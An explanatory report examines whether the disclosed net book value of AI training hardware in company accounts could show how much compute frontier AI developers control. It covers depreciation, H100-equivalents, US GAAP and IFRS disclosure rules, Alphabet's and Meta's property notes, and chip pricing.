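# Compute as a reported fixed asset: can the net book value of training clusters show how much capacity an AI developer has?

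## What accounts record and what a compute monitor needs to know

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers train and run their models on specialised chips, often tens of thousands of them in one data centre. "Compute" refers to both this hardware and the work it can do. A company that buys AI chips records them in its accounts as property, plant and equipment (PPE), the heading for physical assets that a business uses for more than one year. It enters them at cost and then lowers the figure each year. Accountants call the yearly reduction depreciation and the remaining amount the net book value, or carrying amount.

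Companies seldom publish the net book value of their AI chips alone. Investors usually see a total for property and equipment, perhaps split into broad classes. If every owner had to report the net book value of its AI hardware separately, could investors and regulators tell how much computing capacity a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the most capable level) can use? The idea is appealing because companies already record the figure in their ledgers and auditors already check the totals that include it.

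The sums are large enough to follow. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, with over $800 billion projected for 2026. He estimates that a typical 200-megawatt AI training campus costs $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for IT equipment.

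### One purchase, followed through the accounts

Suppose a company pays cash for 1,000 AI chips in October at $40,000 each, the illustrative price in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal 2026). Because the chips will be used for several years, the company capitalises the $40 million cost, which means it records an asset instead of an expense. On the balance sheet, cash falls by $40 million and PPE rises by the same amount. The cash flow statement shows a $40 million outflow under investing activities, and profit does not change.

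The chips still need racks, power and cooling. Until they go into service, their cost sits in a line called construction in progress, and the company charges no depreciation on it. When engineers switch the machines on in January, accountants move the $40 million into the line for servers and depreciation starts. If management expects to use the chips for five years and spreads the cost evenly, the income statement shows an $8 million expense each year. The expense uses no cash, so the cash flow statement adds it back to profit.

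| End of | Recorded cost ($m) | Accumulated depreciation ($m) | Net book value ($m) | Expense in the year ($m) | Chips running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of purchase | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 1 | 40 | 8 | 32 | 8 | 1,000 |
| Year 3 | 40 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 1,000 |
| Year 5 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 8 | 1,000 |
| Year 6 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Year 7, chips scrapped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, net book value is highest before any of the 1,000 chips runs, and it reaches zero while all of them still work. Recorded cost, or the gross carrying amount, tracks the size of the fleet more closely because it stays at $40 million until the company scraps the chips and removes their cost and accumulated depreciation from its books.

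The five-year life in the example is a choice, because under US GAAP, the accounting rules for American companies, useful life is management's best judgment of how long an asset will benefit that particular company (The Dig). Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta write off their AI processors and other hardware over roughly five or six years. Rajgopal's $40,000 chip depreciates by $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight, so two companies with identical chips can publish quite different book values.

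An impairment, or write-down, can also cut net book value suddenly. If the company still has $16 million on the books in year 3 but expects to earn only $12 million from using and eventually selling the chips, US rules require it to write them down to fair value, meaning what a buyer would pay today. If that is $9 million, net book value drops by $7 million, though every chip runs exactly as before. Rajgopal notes that the US test adds up expected cash flows without discounting them, usually for a group of assets together, while the international rules (IFRS) use a discounted figure. A company reporting under IFRS would therefore tend to reach the write-down sooner with the same hardware and forecasts.

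### Compute stock and the H100-equivalent

A monitor of AI capacity wants a physical quantity. Compute stock means all the AI chips that a company owns or controls at a given date, measured by what they can do per second. Because chips differ so much in speed, a bare count will not do. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after a widely used Nvidia chip. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, and multiplying by the number of chips:

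H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

The H100's reference speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Amazon's Trainium2 chip peaks at 1,299 trillion, so 1,000 of them count as about 656 H100 equivalents (H100e). Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. For chips that cannot work in 8-bit precision, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed instead.

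These are rated speeds. Chips also differ in memory and energy use, and Rajgopal remarks that "the same capability" is hard to pin down for that reason. Still, an H100 counts as one H100e both on the day it arrives and six years later, whereas its book value falls over that time.

### Owned, switched on, controlled, used for training

A company's compute can mean the chips it owns, the chips it can use, or the chips it is using for training. Suppose a cloud company owns 100,000 chips, of which 15,000 are still in crates or in half-finished data halls. It rents 50,000 to an AI developer, which trains its next model on 20,000 and answers customers' queries with the other 30,000. All 100,000 chips are included in the cloud company's property, plant and equipment, and none are in the developer's. A monitor needs the 50,000 figure to estimate what the developer could train and the 20,000 figure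 to estimate what it is training now.

Ownership is the first complication in practice. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners informally, without legal or financial criteria, because it wants to describe which companies control the world's AI compute. Some of the chips it credits to a technology company belong partly to a data centre developer or to outside investors. Epoch AI advises against using its figures to study companies' assets from a financial perspective. The same mismatch affects attempts to estimate a company's chips from its assets.

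Fewer chips are in operation than vendors have sold. Nvidia and its rivals record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and installation then takes weeks or months. For OpenAI, Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters. If deliveries double the fleet every year, that lag makes the delivered stock 9 to 41 per cent larger than the working stock.

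Accounts and capacity differ most on the question of control. Cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. What counts as control is also debatable, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the two developers' models for their own cloud customers. The developer may earn revenue from those chips without being able to move them to research. Epoch AI reckons that its estimates for the two companies change by around 10 to 25 per cent depending on whether it counts those chips.

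Training is the hardest of the four to observe from outside. Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers, and DeepMind uses its share both to train models and to run them. Epoch AI tries to separate frontier AI from "core business" work such as choosing which advertisements to display, but concedes that the line is not clean. Control may matter more to a regulator than current use, because a developer that uses 30,000 chips to serve customers today can move many of them to a training run next month.

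### Why outsiders want the figure

Investors worry about obsolescence, returns and obligations. On obsolescence, Rajgopal reports investor Michael Burry's estimate that the largest technology firms will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Rajgopal also reports the reply of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal thinks the fact that old chips still work doesn't settle whether the accounting is right or whether the investment earns enough. This dispute matters less to a monitor of capacity, because an old chip that still works provides compute however much depreciation its owner has charged against profit.

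GlobeSt (2025), drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, describes how companies treat data centres and the equipment inside them as long-term construction projects without giving the cost of each part. This makes returns difficult to judge. Obligations are also difficult to judge. Morales (2026), in *AI tech companies have ‘hidden debt’ worth around $1.65 trillion, report claims*, describes data centre commitments of five technology companies that appear in footnotes and amount to 122 per cent of the debt on their balance sheets. An accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, has asked for clear disclosure of data centre financing, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About AI Data Center Financing*.

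Regulators worry instead about who can train the most capable models and when that group changes. A brief from the United Nations (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising means of verifying what frontier developers do, since nobody can yet reliably verify the inner workings of the models. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would have required companies to report every quarter on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and on fast-networked clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. In 8-bit operations, the cluster threshold is roughly 50,000 H100e. At peak speed such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days, though real training runs reach only part of the peak.

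### Has anyone proposed this?

No published proposal seems to ask companies to disclose the book value of AI hardware so that outsiders can monitor AI capacity, though several come close in one of two ways.

Writers on AI governance have proposed using financial records, but mostly to measure things other than the capacity a developer holds. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list "financial intelligence" among ten ways to catch violations. Banks would flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, and governments would compare payments with customs data. They expect evaders to use shell companies. This method detects purchases as they happen but doesn't produce an audited total of what a company holds. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want developers to file auditable,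 itemised reports modelled on SEC filings. But they count the operations and money that went into one AI model, and their definition of development excludes hardware procurement.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking compute's share of a company's research spending, because companies already keep these figures for budgets and taxes. A rising share would suggest that machines are taking over research from people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes compute spending and capital expenditure plans among the data that forecasters should use in their models. Neither work calls for data on the stock of hardware recorded on the balance sheet.

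Work on investor protection has come closer to the figure itself, though not in order to monitor capacity. The closest is *Petition for Rulemaking Pursuant to SEC Rule 192* (Gillis, 2026), which asked the SEC in July to require a schedule of AI compute assets by the year they entered service. Companies would report gross and net carrying amounts, useful lives, retirements and impairments for each broad class of chip. They would also report how much of the capacity serves customers, internal products or research, and how much is idle. The year and chip class would help a compute monitor convert dollars into H100e, and the split by use could help it judge who the chips work for. The schedule would not include chip counts or any information about rented capacity.

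Three weeks later, Čule Kulaš (2026), in *Petition for Rulemaking Pursuant to Rule 192*, asked for companies' obligations (leases, purchase commitments and guarantees) to be disclosed project by project, along with "contracted critical IT capacity or another appropriate nonproprietary capacity measure". He also cautions about totals like the $1.65 trillion, arguing that companies' definitions and reporting periods differ so much that nobody can confidently reproduce some of the figures in circulation, and that "off-balance-sheet debt" lumps real debts together with contracts that are not debts. Lee (2026), in *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disaggregated Disclosure of Cloud Revenue*, had earlier asked cloud companies to separate the revenue they earn from AI developers in which they have invested.

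The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US GAAP, opened a research project on data infrastructure in April 2026. The project may examine the depreciation period for servers, according to CFO Brew's *FASB is analyzing data center accounting trends* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Accounting Board Researches Private Credit, Data Investments* (2026) reports that the staff's findings will help the board decide whether to consider new rules.

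### Five tests

Whether a disclosed book value could work as a measure of capacity depends on five things.

- *Coverage*: which developers must publish the figure? Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic, both private at the time, owed the public no regular reports. (Anthropic has since listed its shares, as the Associated Press reported in November 2026.) The blogger dornamoini, in *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, would make companies file once they reach a certain size or influence, listed or not.
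- *Completeness*: does the figure take in all the compute a developer can call on, and leave out what is not compute? Rented chips and the assets of separate financing companies can be missing, while buildings and cooling plant can slip in.
- *Conversion*: can an outsider get from dollars to H100e within a tolerable error? Rajgopal observes that the date of purchase matters: two identical chips can stand in the books at different costs if the company bought one of them while supply was short and prices were high.
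- *Attribution*: whose work do the chips do, and is it frontier training, service to customers or something unrelated to frontier AI?
- *Timeliness*: does the figure arrive early enough for anyone to act on it? American listed companies now report quarterly. The SEC has proposed to let them do so half as often, and InvestmentNews' *WallStreetBets takes on the SEC* describes the objections. On a half-yearly schedule, a developer could install a large cluster and finish a training run on it before the chips appeared in any published balance sheet.

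## Find which developers must publish accounts and what those must show

An outsider who wants the book value of a developer's chips first needs to know whether the law requires the company to publish accounts. That depends on where the company lists its shares and where it is incorporated, not on what it trains. As of December 2026, most of the largest American developers publish accounts, and the main exception is OpenAI.

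### Who files

Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have for years filed audited annual accounts with the SEC on Form 10-K and unaudited accounts for the other three quarters on Form 10-Q. Two more developers joined them in 2026. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, the maker of the Grok models, published its prospectus on 20 May ahead of a Nasdaq listing planned for 12 June (Your AI Reference, 2026). Anthropic followed in November. On the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic ticks the box for a "non-accelerated filer", the category in which newly listed companies start, which gives them more time to file than large, established companies get. It doesn't claim the lighter requirements for "emerging growth" companies.

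These two listings are of limited use for monitoring compute. SpaceX's property includes rockets, launch sites and satellites as well as xAI's data centres. Cloud partners own nearly all the compute Anthropic uses, so its notes on leases and purchase commitments will probably be more useful than its property note.

OpenAI is still private. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC in June and had not decided on timing. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said it expected to be ready for a listing in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). SEC staff review such drafts privately, and the company need not publish its filing until 15 days before it begins marketing the shares. OpenAI appears not to have published it yet.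 When it does, outsiders should get two year-end balance sheets at once. Until then, they can only look for traces in the accounts of its listed suppliers.

Several Chinese developers publish accounts through their Hong Kong listings. Tencent reports under IFRS. The specialist model developers Zhipu and MiniMax, which both listed in January 2026, use IFRS or Hong Kong's almost identical version. Alibaba is also listed in Hong Kong but reports under US GAAP, so the place of listing doesn't determine which accounting standards a company uses. Private companies such as DeepSeek publish nothing comparable.

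British law requires even private companies to file accounts on a public register, Companies House, so Google DeepMind's British company files its own although Alphabet owns it. Those accounts cover only what that legal entity owns. Alphabet manages its data centre equipment centrally for the whole group, so the British accounts probably omit most of the servers that DeepMind's researchers use.

### What the two rulebooks require

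*International Accounting Standard 16 Property, Plant and Equipment* (IAS 16), issued by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), sets the international rule. For each class of asset, a company must report the recorded cost and accumulated depreciation at the beginning and end of the year, the useful lives or depreciation rates, and the depreciation method. It must also publish a reconciliation showing how the class's net book value moved from the opening figure to the closing one, with separate lines for purchases, disposals, takeovers, write-downs, depreciation and currency movements.

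The American rule is in Topic 360 of the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC 360), which the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) maintains. A company must disclose its depreciation expense for the period, the balances of major classes of depreciable assets "by nature or function", accumulated depreciation either by class or as one total, and a general description of its depreciation methods.

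| | IFRS (IAS 16) | US GAAP (ASC 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cost | Every class, opening and closing | Every major class, at the balance sheet date |
| Accumulated depreciation | Every class | By class or as one total |
| The year's movements | Full reconciliation for every class | Total depreciation, plus any impairments; no reconciliation |
| Useful lives | Lives or rates for every class | Methods only, though companies usually add the lives |
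| Contracts to buy more equipment | Total amount | Covered by separate rules on purchase obligations |
| Idle equipment, and fully depreciated equipment still in use | Encouraged | No requirement |

Most frontier developers with large fleets follow the American rules, and without the reconciliation, outsiders lose a good deal of information. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* lists quarterly depreciation and amortisation charges for Meta that add up to $18.3 billion in 2025. Yet accumulated depreciation rose by only $14.0 billion over the year, according to the property table copied in edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* (2026). Most of the $4.3 billion difference presumably left the books with equipment that Meta scrapped or sold, although a little of the charge relates to intangible assets. This estimate covers offices and servers together,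 whereas IAS 16's figures would let a reader do the same sum for servers alone.

The last row of the table matters more for compute than for most industries, because a fully depreciated chip can still compute. The IASB notes that investors may find the original cost of such equipment relevant, but it only encourages companies to disclose it. In 2009 the committee that interprets the international standards recommended that the board review all such encouraged disclosures and either make them compulsory or delete them, but the standard still only encourages this one.

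IFRS also allows a company to carry a whole class of equipment at fair value, updated regularly, instead of at cost less depreciation. A company that did this for servers would still have to disclose the cost-based figure, so outsiders could see that figure either way.

### Who decides what counts as a class

Management decides how to divide assets into classes. The auditor can object, and so can a regulator such as the SEC, whose staff send companies questions about their filings. IAS 16 defines a class as assets "of a similar nature and use" in the company's operations, and its nine examples include ships, aircraft and office equipment but not servers. "Computer equipment" appears only in the machine-readable labels attached to the standard. It is marked there as common practice, which means the board created the label because enough companies report such a line.

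Under the existing wording, an accountant can easily defend putting AI chips in the same class as other servers, because both are servers, both stand in data centres, and most owners depreciate them over the same period. The argument for a separate class is that a company uses the machines that train its models quite differently from those that run its payroll. Different useful lives would strengthen that argument, but they haven't forced a split. Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five at the start of 2025, citing the pace of AI development, but it still reports servers and warehouse machinery together in one line for equipment.

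Materiality, the accountant's test of what is important enough to disclose, doesn't fill the gap. In American law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the total mix of information. Under the international definition, information is material if leaving it out could influence the decisions of investors and lenders. Both definitions are based on what matters to people who provide money, so a regulator's wish to know who could train a dangerous model doesn't make a fact material.

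The threshold also rises with the size of the company. Accountants often begin with 5 per cent of pre-tax profit, although SEC staff warn them against relying on that number alone. Alphabet earned $158.8 billion before tax in 2025, and 5 per cent of that is $7.9 billion, enough for nearly 200,000 chips at the $40,000 each used earlier. If each chip counted as one H100e, that would be about four times the cluster size at which the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 to require reporting.

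AI hardware at the largest companies is far above any such threshold, but materiality mostly excuses companies from required disclosures that are too small to matter, rather than requiring extra ones. Both rulebooks also have a general requirement to add whatever readers need to understand the accounts, and an investor could argue that this now covers chips. The large American companies have not interpreted it as requiring a separate line.

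### Alphabet's property note, line by line

The annual report that Alphabet published for 2025 contains one table on property and equipment.

| At 31 December, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical infrastructure | 141.9 | 203.7 |
| Office space | 45.4 | 48.3 |
| Corporate and other assets | 12.6 | 14.5 |
| In service, at cost | 199.8 | 266.5 |
| Less accumulated depreciation | (79.4) | (98.5) |
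| Add assets not yet in service | 50.6 | 78.6 |
| Property and equipment, net | 171.0 | 246.6 |

The technical infrastructure line includes the working chips, along with data centre land, buildings, fittings in leased buildings and network equipment. According to a footnote, servers and network equipment made up approximately 60 per cent of the total in both years, or about $122 billion in 2025 and $85 billion in 2024. If the true share is anywhere between 57.5 and 62.5 per cent, the 2025 figure could be between $117 billion and $127 billion. The $10 billion difference would buy about 250,000 chips at $40,000 each.

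*Office space, and corporate and other assets.* An estimator can set these aside, since almost none of this is compute.

Alphabet reports one total for accumulated depreciation on everything in service, as US GAAP allows. Its accounts therefore don't reveal the net book value of its chips, because readers can't tell how much of the $98.5 billion total belongs to servers and network equipment. If all of it did, that equipment would have a net book value of about $24 billion. If none did, the net book value would be the full $122 billion. The true figure is well inside those limits. Alphabet states that it depreciates servers and network equipment over six years and buildings over seven to 40, which helps a little, but any narrower range depends on the estimator's own assumptions.

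*Assets not yet in service*, which other companies call construction in progress, make up nearly a third of the net total. The category includes half-built data centres and servers awaiting assembly, without separating the two.

Alphabet's "property and equipment, net" includes equipment held under finance leases, which the accounts treat as purchases because they are so similar.

Meta's table is better in one respect, because it lists servers and network assets separately and a reader needn't multiply by a rounded percentage. Their recorded cost was $68.4 billion in 2024 and $98.0 billion in 2025, when it made up 42 per cent of the total for all Meta's property. But Meta, too, gives only one figure for accumulated depreciation, covering all its property. Microsoft reports computer equipment together with software.

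None of the four separates AI chips from the ordinary servers that store photographs and deliver web pages. Outsiders also don't know how many AI chips each company has, which models they are, when it bought them, or what share network switches take up. Google's figures are harder to interpret because it uses both its own processors and Nvidia's, which probably have very different costs for the same speed.

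### What segments and the new expense rule add

Large companies must also break their results down by segment, meaning the parts of the business that top management reviews separately. Segment figures could in principle show what a company uses its hardware for. Under both rulebooks, however, a company reports the assets of each segment only if its chief decision-maker receives that information. Alphabet states that its chief executive does not evaluate segments on their assets, so it publishes none by segment. Amazon does publish property for each segment, including its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services, but that figure, too, combines AI chips with buildings and ordinary cloud servers.

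Alphabet gives one clue on the expense side. It charges data centre costs to its segments, generally according to usage, headcount or revenue, but reports some shared AI research separately, including the infrastructure used to develop its general AI models. Those costs fall under a residual category called Alphabet-level activities, which lost $9.2 billion in 2023, $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. The rise fits a growing research effort, but it is hard to infer more because the category also includes salaries, philanthropy, corporate overheads and legal fines, including a $3.5 billion charge for a European fine in 2025.

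Alphabet also splits its long-lived assets by geography. At the end of 2025, it had $195.3 billion in the United States and $66.5 billion elsewhere, including the value of operating leases. A national regulator might care about that split, but the figures also include assets such as offices and cables.

From 2027, FASB's *Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* (2024), an American accounting rule also known as ASU 2024-03, will require listed companies to state how much of each main expense line, such as cost of revenues or research and development, consists of employee pay, depreciation and a few other items. Outsiders today generally see only a company's total depreciation, but under the new rule companies will report the depreciation within research and development separately. If a developer allocates the depreciation on its machines to departments by usage, that figure will rise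 and fall with the share of the machines working on research.

The reported depreciation will still combine AI chips with laboratories and desks. It will also exclude rented compute, because cloud fees aren't depreciation, so the rule should reveal much more about Meta than about Anthropic.

The rule applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, and to quarterly reports a year later. Meta and Alphabet will therefore publish the first annual split early in 2028 and the first quarterly one that spring. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so its first figures are due in the summer of 2028.

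### How old the figure is when it appears

Large American companies report faster than the law requires. Meta filed its 2025 annual report on 29 January 2026, 29 days after the year ended, and Alphabet filed on 5 February, according to edgar.tools (2026). Meta (2026) also published its results for the quarter to 30 June after 29 days. A company records equipment when it takes control of it, even if it hasn't paid yet. Alphabet, for example, had $8.9 billion of unpaid bills for property at the end of 2025. Chips can therefore appear in the published total about one month after they arrive if they come on the last day of a quarter, or about four months after if they come on the first.

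| Who publishes | Period covered | Time to publish | Longest wait for a delivery to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Alphabet, in practice | Quarter | 4 to 5 weeks | About 4 months |
| Newly listed US company, legal limit | Quarter | 45 days, or 90 after the year-end | About 6 months |
| Hong Kong company, legal limit | Half-year | 2 months, or 3 after the year-end | About 9 months |
| Private British company, legal limit | Year | 9 months | About 21 months |

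Some Hong Kong companies, Tencent among them, choose to report every quarter. Even four months is long beside a training run.

These waits apply to total property, which every balance sheet shows. The breakdown by class can take longer, because American rules let companies condense their quarterly accounts and require the class table only once a year. On that minimum schedule, servers delivered to Meta on 2 January 2025 would first have appeared in a class line on 29 January 2026, almost 13 months later. They would have appeared under servers only if Meta had put them into service by the end of December 2025. *AI data center construction* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026) lists the decision that a project is "placed in service" among the matters on which companies lack consistent project-level detail, so an outsider cannot tell when a given cluster moved into the servers line.

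## Work out what is inside the capitalised cost

A cluster's cost eventually moves to the servers line, which includes both the price the company paid for the machines and the cost of getting them working. An estimator therefore has to subtract the costs that aren't for chips and then find the price this company paid for each chip.

### What the company adds and what it expenses

Under the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 16 Property, Plant and Equipment*, the cost of a server starts with the purchase price after discounts and rebates, including import duties and any purchase tax the company can't reclaim. The company then adds what it spends directly on getting the server into place and working. Examples in CPDbox's *What are directly attributable costs?* include site preparation, delivery, installation, testing and the pay of staff who work on the construction. A company building an AI cluster also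 capitalises the network switches and cables it buys.

A company stops adding costs to the asset once the machines can operate as management intends, even if nobody is using them yet. Under the IASB standard, day-to-day servicing and redeployment are expenses, so a company that moves 10,000 chips to another hall doesn't add the cost of the move to their recorded cost. Electricity is also an expense. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with 1 gigawatt of IT power (the electricity drawn by the computing equipment alone) costs $8.5 billion a year in total, with the purchase cost spread over the equipment's life. Its assumptions about price and use imply an electricity bill of about $590 million a year, or 7 per cent of the total.

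The US rules reach much the same result. Cost includes what a company necessarily spends to bring an asset to the condition and location it needs for its intended use. The two sets of rules differ mainly at the edges:

| Item | IFRS | US GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Price, delivery, installation, testing | Capitalise | Capitalise |
| Interest during construction | Capitalise if the asset takes a substantial time to get ready | Capitalise on assets a company has built for its own use, if the effect is material |
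| Income from investing borrowed money before spending it | Deduct from the interest | Normally no deduction |
| Restoring the site at the end | Include legal duties and the company's own firm public commitments | Include legal duties |
| Repairs, electricity, general overheads | Expense | Expense |

Suppose a company spends $8.2 billion evenly over 18 months on a campus and pays 6 per cent on its debt. The average balance is $4.1 billion, so the company adds about $370 million of interest, or 4.5 per cent, to the recorded cost. Neither US GAAP nor IFRS lets a company capitalise more interest than it incurs, so a rival that built the same campus without any debt would add nothing. The treatment of the chips is less clear-cut. IAS 23, the international standard on interest, excludes assets that are ready for use when bought, which describes a finished server. But a company might treat the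 server as part of a larger campus still under construction.

Software can take up much more of the recorded cost than interest does. Kroll, a valuation firm, reports in *Valuing AI Servers* (2026) that software, licences, warranties and support made up 30 to 40 per cent of the capitalised cost of advanced AI servers in some of its recent studies. The share was 10 to 15 per cent for the previous generation and had been below 5 per cent for ordinary servers. Kroll advises companies on property tax, and a larger software share can mean a smaller tax bill, so its estimates may be too high. If they are right, a rising cost per server partly reflects licences that add nothing to the chips' rated speed.

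### How much of a campus is chips

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Data Centers*, estimates that a 200-megawatt training campus costs $8.2 billion, and splits the IT equipment by type. Most of this equipment is servers built around graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.

| Part of the campus | Cost ($bn) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre building, including cooling | 2.2 | 27% |
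| Substations and grid connection | 0.4 | 5% |
| GPU servers, with the memory attached to the chips | 3.9 | 48% |
| Networking | 0.8 | 10% |
| Storage | 0.4 | 5% |
| Ordinary processors and control machines | 0.2 | 2% |
| Racks and integration | 0.3 | 3% |
| Total | 8.2 | 100% |

The March draft of the paper gets the $5.6 billion for IT by assuming that GPU work takes up 70 per cent of the campus's 200 megawatts, at $40 million per megawatt. The September draft describes the same $5.6 billion differently. Of the 200 megawatts, about 167 reach the computing equipment, enough for about 1,170 of Nvidia's GB300 racks, each holding 72 chips. Van Nieuwerburgh prices each rack at $4 million in that draft, so the racks cost about $4.7 billion, or 57 per cent of the campus's cost. This share is higher than 48 per cent because a complete rack also contains ordinary processors and some of the networking.

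Dividing the whole $8.2 billion by the price of a rack gives 2,050 racks instead of 1,170, an overcount of 75 per cent. The full cost of the campus is about $97,000 per chip.

Other breakdowns put the share higher or lower. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* puts the physical and electrical infrastructure at 30 to 50 per cent of a data centre's capital cost. If it is 50 per cent, Van Nieuwerburgh's split of the IT equipment would make GPU servers 35 per cent of the total. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, put GPUs at 39 per cent and networking at 13 per cent in October 2025.

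These shares describe a new campus devoted to AI. A large technology company's balance sheet also includes offices, older data centres and ordinary servers, so the share of AI chips is lower. Servers and network assets make up 42 per cent of Meta's property at cost. If they had the same mix as Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, GPU servers would be 70 per cent of them, about $69 billion, or 29 per cent of all Meta's property. The true share in service is probably lower, since Meta also needs ordinary servers to run its social networks.

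Epoch AI found a similar figure for purchases. It used analysts' estimates of Nvidia's sales to Microsoft and Meta, which reached about 30 per cent of the two companies' capital expenditure in 2024. The share varies by company. Oracle leases its data centres, and it told investors that the "vast majority" of its capital spending went on equipment. Chips therefore probably make up a larger share of the assets on Oracle's balance sheet than on Amazon's, because Amazon also pays for warehouses.

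Rack prices are also uncertain, even for a single model. Kroll puts current Nvidia racks at up to $3.5 million, while Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* cites reports of $2.8 million to $3.4 million for the GB200 and $6 million to $6.5 million for the newer GB300. At $6 million each, the racks on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus would cost $7 billion, more than his budget for all IT equipment. Published purchase totals can also mislead. The *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips, but Epoch AI points out that such racks typically cost less than $50,000 per chip with networking, or about $20 billion in all. The larger figure may have included a later expansion or equipment other than computers.

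### Why the same capacity can be recorded at different costs

Google records the processors it designs itself, called TPUs, at what it pays Broadcom and other suppliers to make them. The price it pays for GPUs also includes Nvidia's profit. Rasgon puts Nvidia's gross margin at about 70 per cent and its gross profit at about 29 per cent of all spending on AI data centres. He estimates that using racks of custom chips cuts the total cost of a data centre by about 19 per cent. That saving is per gigawatt, and a gigawatt of custom chips may not do the same amount of work as a gigawatt of GPUs.

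Accounting rules widen the gap a little further. A company that builds an asset for itself can't include an internal profit in the asset's cost, and under US rules the pay of Google's chip designers is a research expense. Nvidia has to recover its designers' pay through its chip prices, so that cost ends up in its customers' property accounts.

Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025 and received roughly 2 million, or about $6,250 each, excluding servers and networking. For Nvidia GPUs in late 2025, Epoch AI uses a price of $30,000 to $40,000 or more. The gap is smaller per unit of capacity, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips are much faster than an H100. Epoch AI counts about 100,000 Blackwells at the Abilene campus in Texas as 250,000 H100e, which would put them at $12,000 to $16,000 per H100e. If the average TPU delivered in 2025 was as fast as an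 H100, Google recorded about half as much for the same capacity. If it was only half as fast, TPUs cost about $12,500 per H100e and the gap almost disappears. An estimator who doesn't know which TPUs Google bought can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

Two companies may soon record the same type of chip in their accounts at different prices. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUv7 chips from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, according to Epoch AI.

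*Discounts for large buyers.* The largest cloud and internet companies, often called hyperscalers, pay about 5 to 10 per cent less for Nvidia servers than smaller AI cloud companies do, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI works out how many more chips this gives them than the average market price would suggest. Let P be the full price, d the discount and h the hyperscalers' share of the market. Hyperscalers pay P(1 − d) per chip and everyone else pays P, so the average price is

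h × P(1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P(1 − h×d)

Dividing the average price by the hyperscaler's price gives the number of chips it gets for each chip that the average price implies:

factor = P(1 − h×d) ÷ P(1 − d) = (1 − h×d) ÷ (1 − d)

P cancels, so the full price isn't needed. With h = 50% and d = 5%, the factor is 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03. With d = 10%, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. A hyperscaler that spends $10 billion when the average price is $40,000 per chip would therefore get about 257,000 to 264,000 chips instead of 250,000.

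In this formula, h is the share of chips, but Epoch AI's 50 per cent is a share of Nvidia's revenue. Discounted chips bring in less revenue each, so half the revenue means slightly more than half the chips. Correcting for this only lowers the larger factor from 1.056 to 1.053. The starting price matters more. An estimator who divides a hyperscaler's recorded cost by the full price that smaller buyers pay needs a bigger correction, 1 ÷ (1 − d), which is 1.05 to 1.11.

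A supplier can lower its price without changing the invoice by giving the buyer credits or warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The buyer normally deducts the value of either from the recorded cost of the equipment. In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD agreed to give OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, in stages as OpenAI deployed AMD's chips and AMD's share price rose. If chips invoiced at $40 million came with warrants worth $4 million, the buyer would normally record the chips at $36 million.

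OpenAI rents most of its compute, however, so a cloud company may buy the chips while OpenAI receives the warrants. The cloud company could then record the full price, even though the supplier has in effect given OpenAI a discount.

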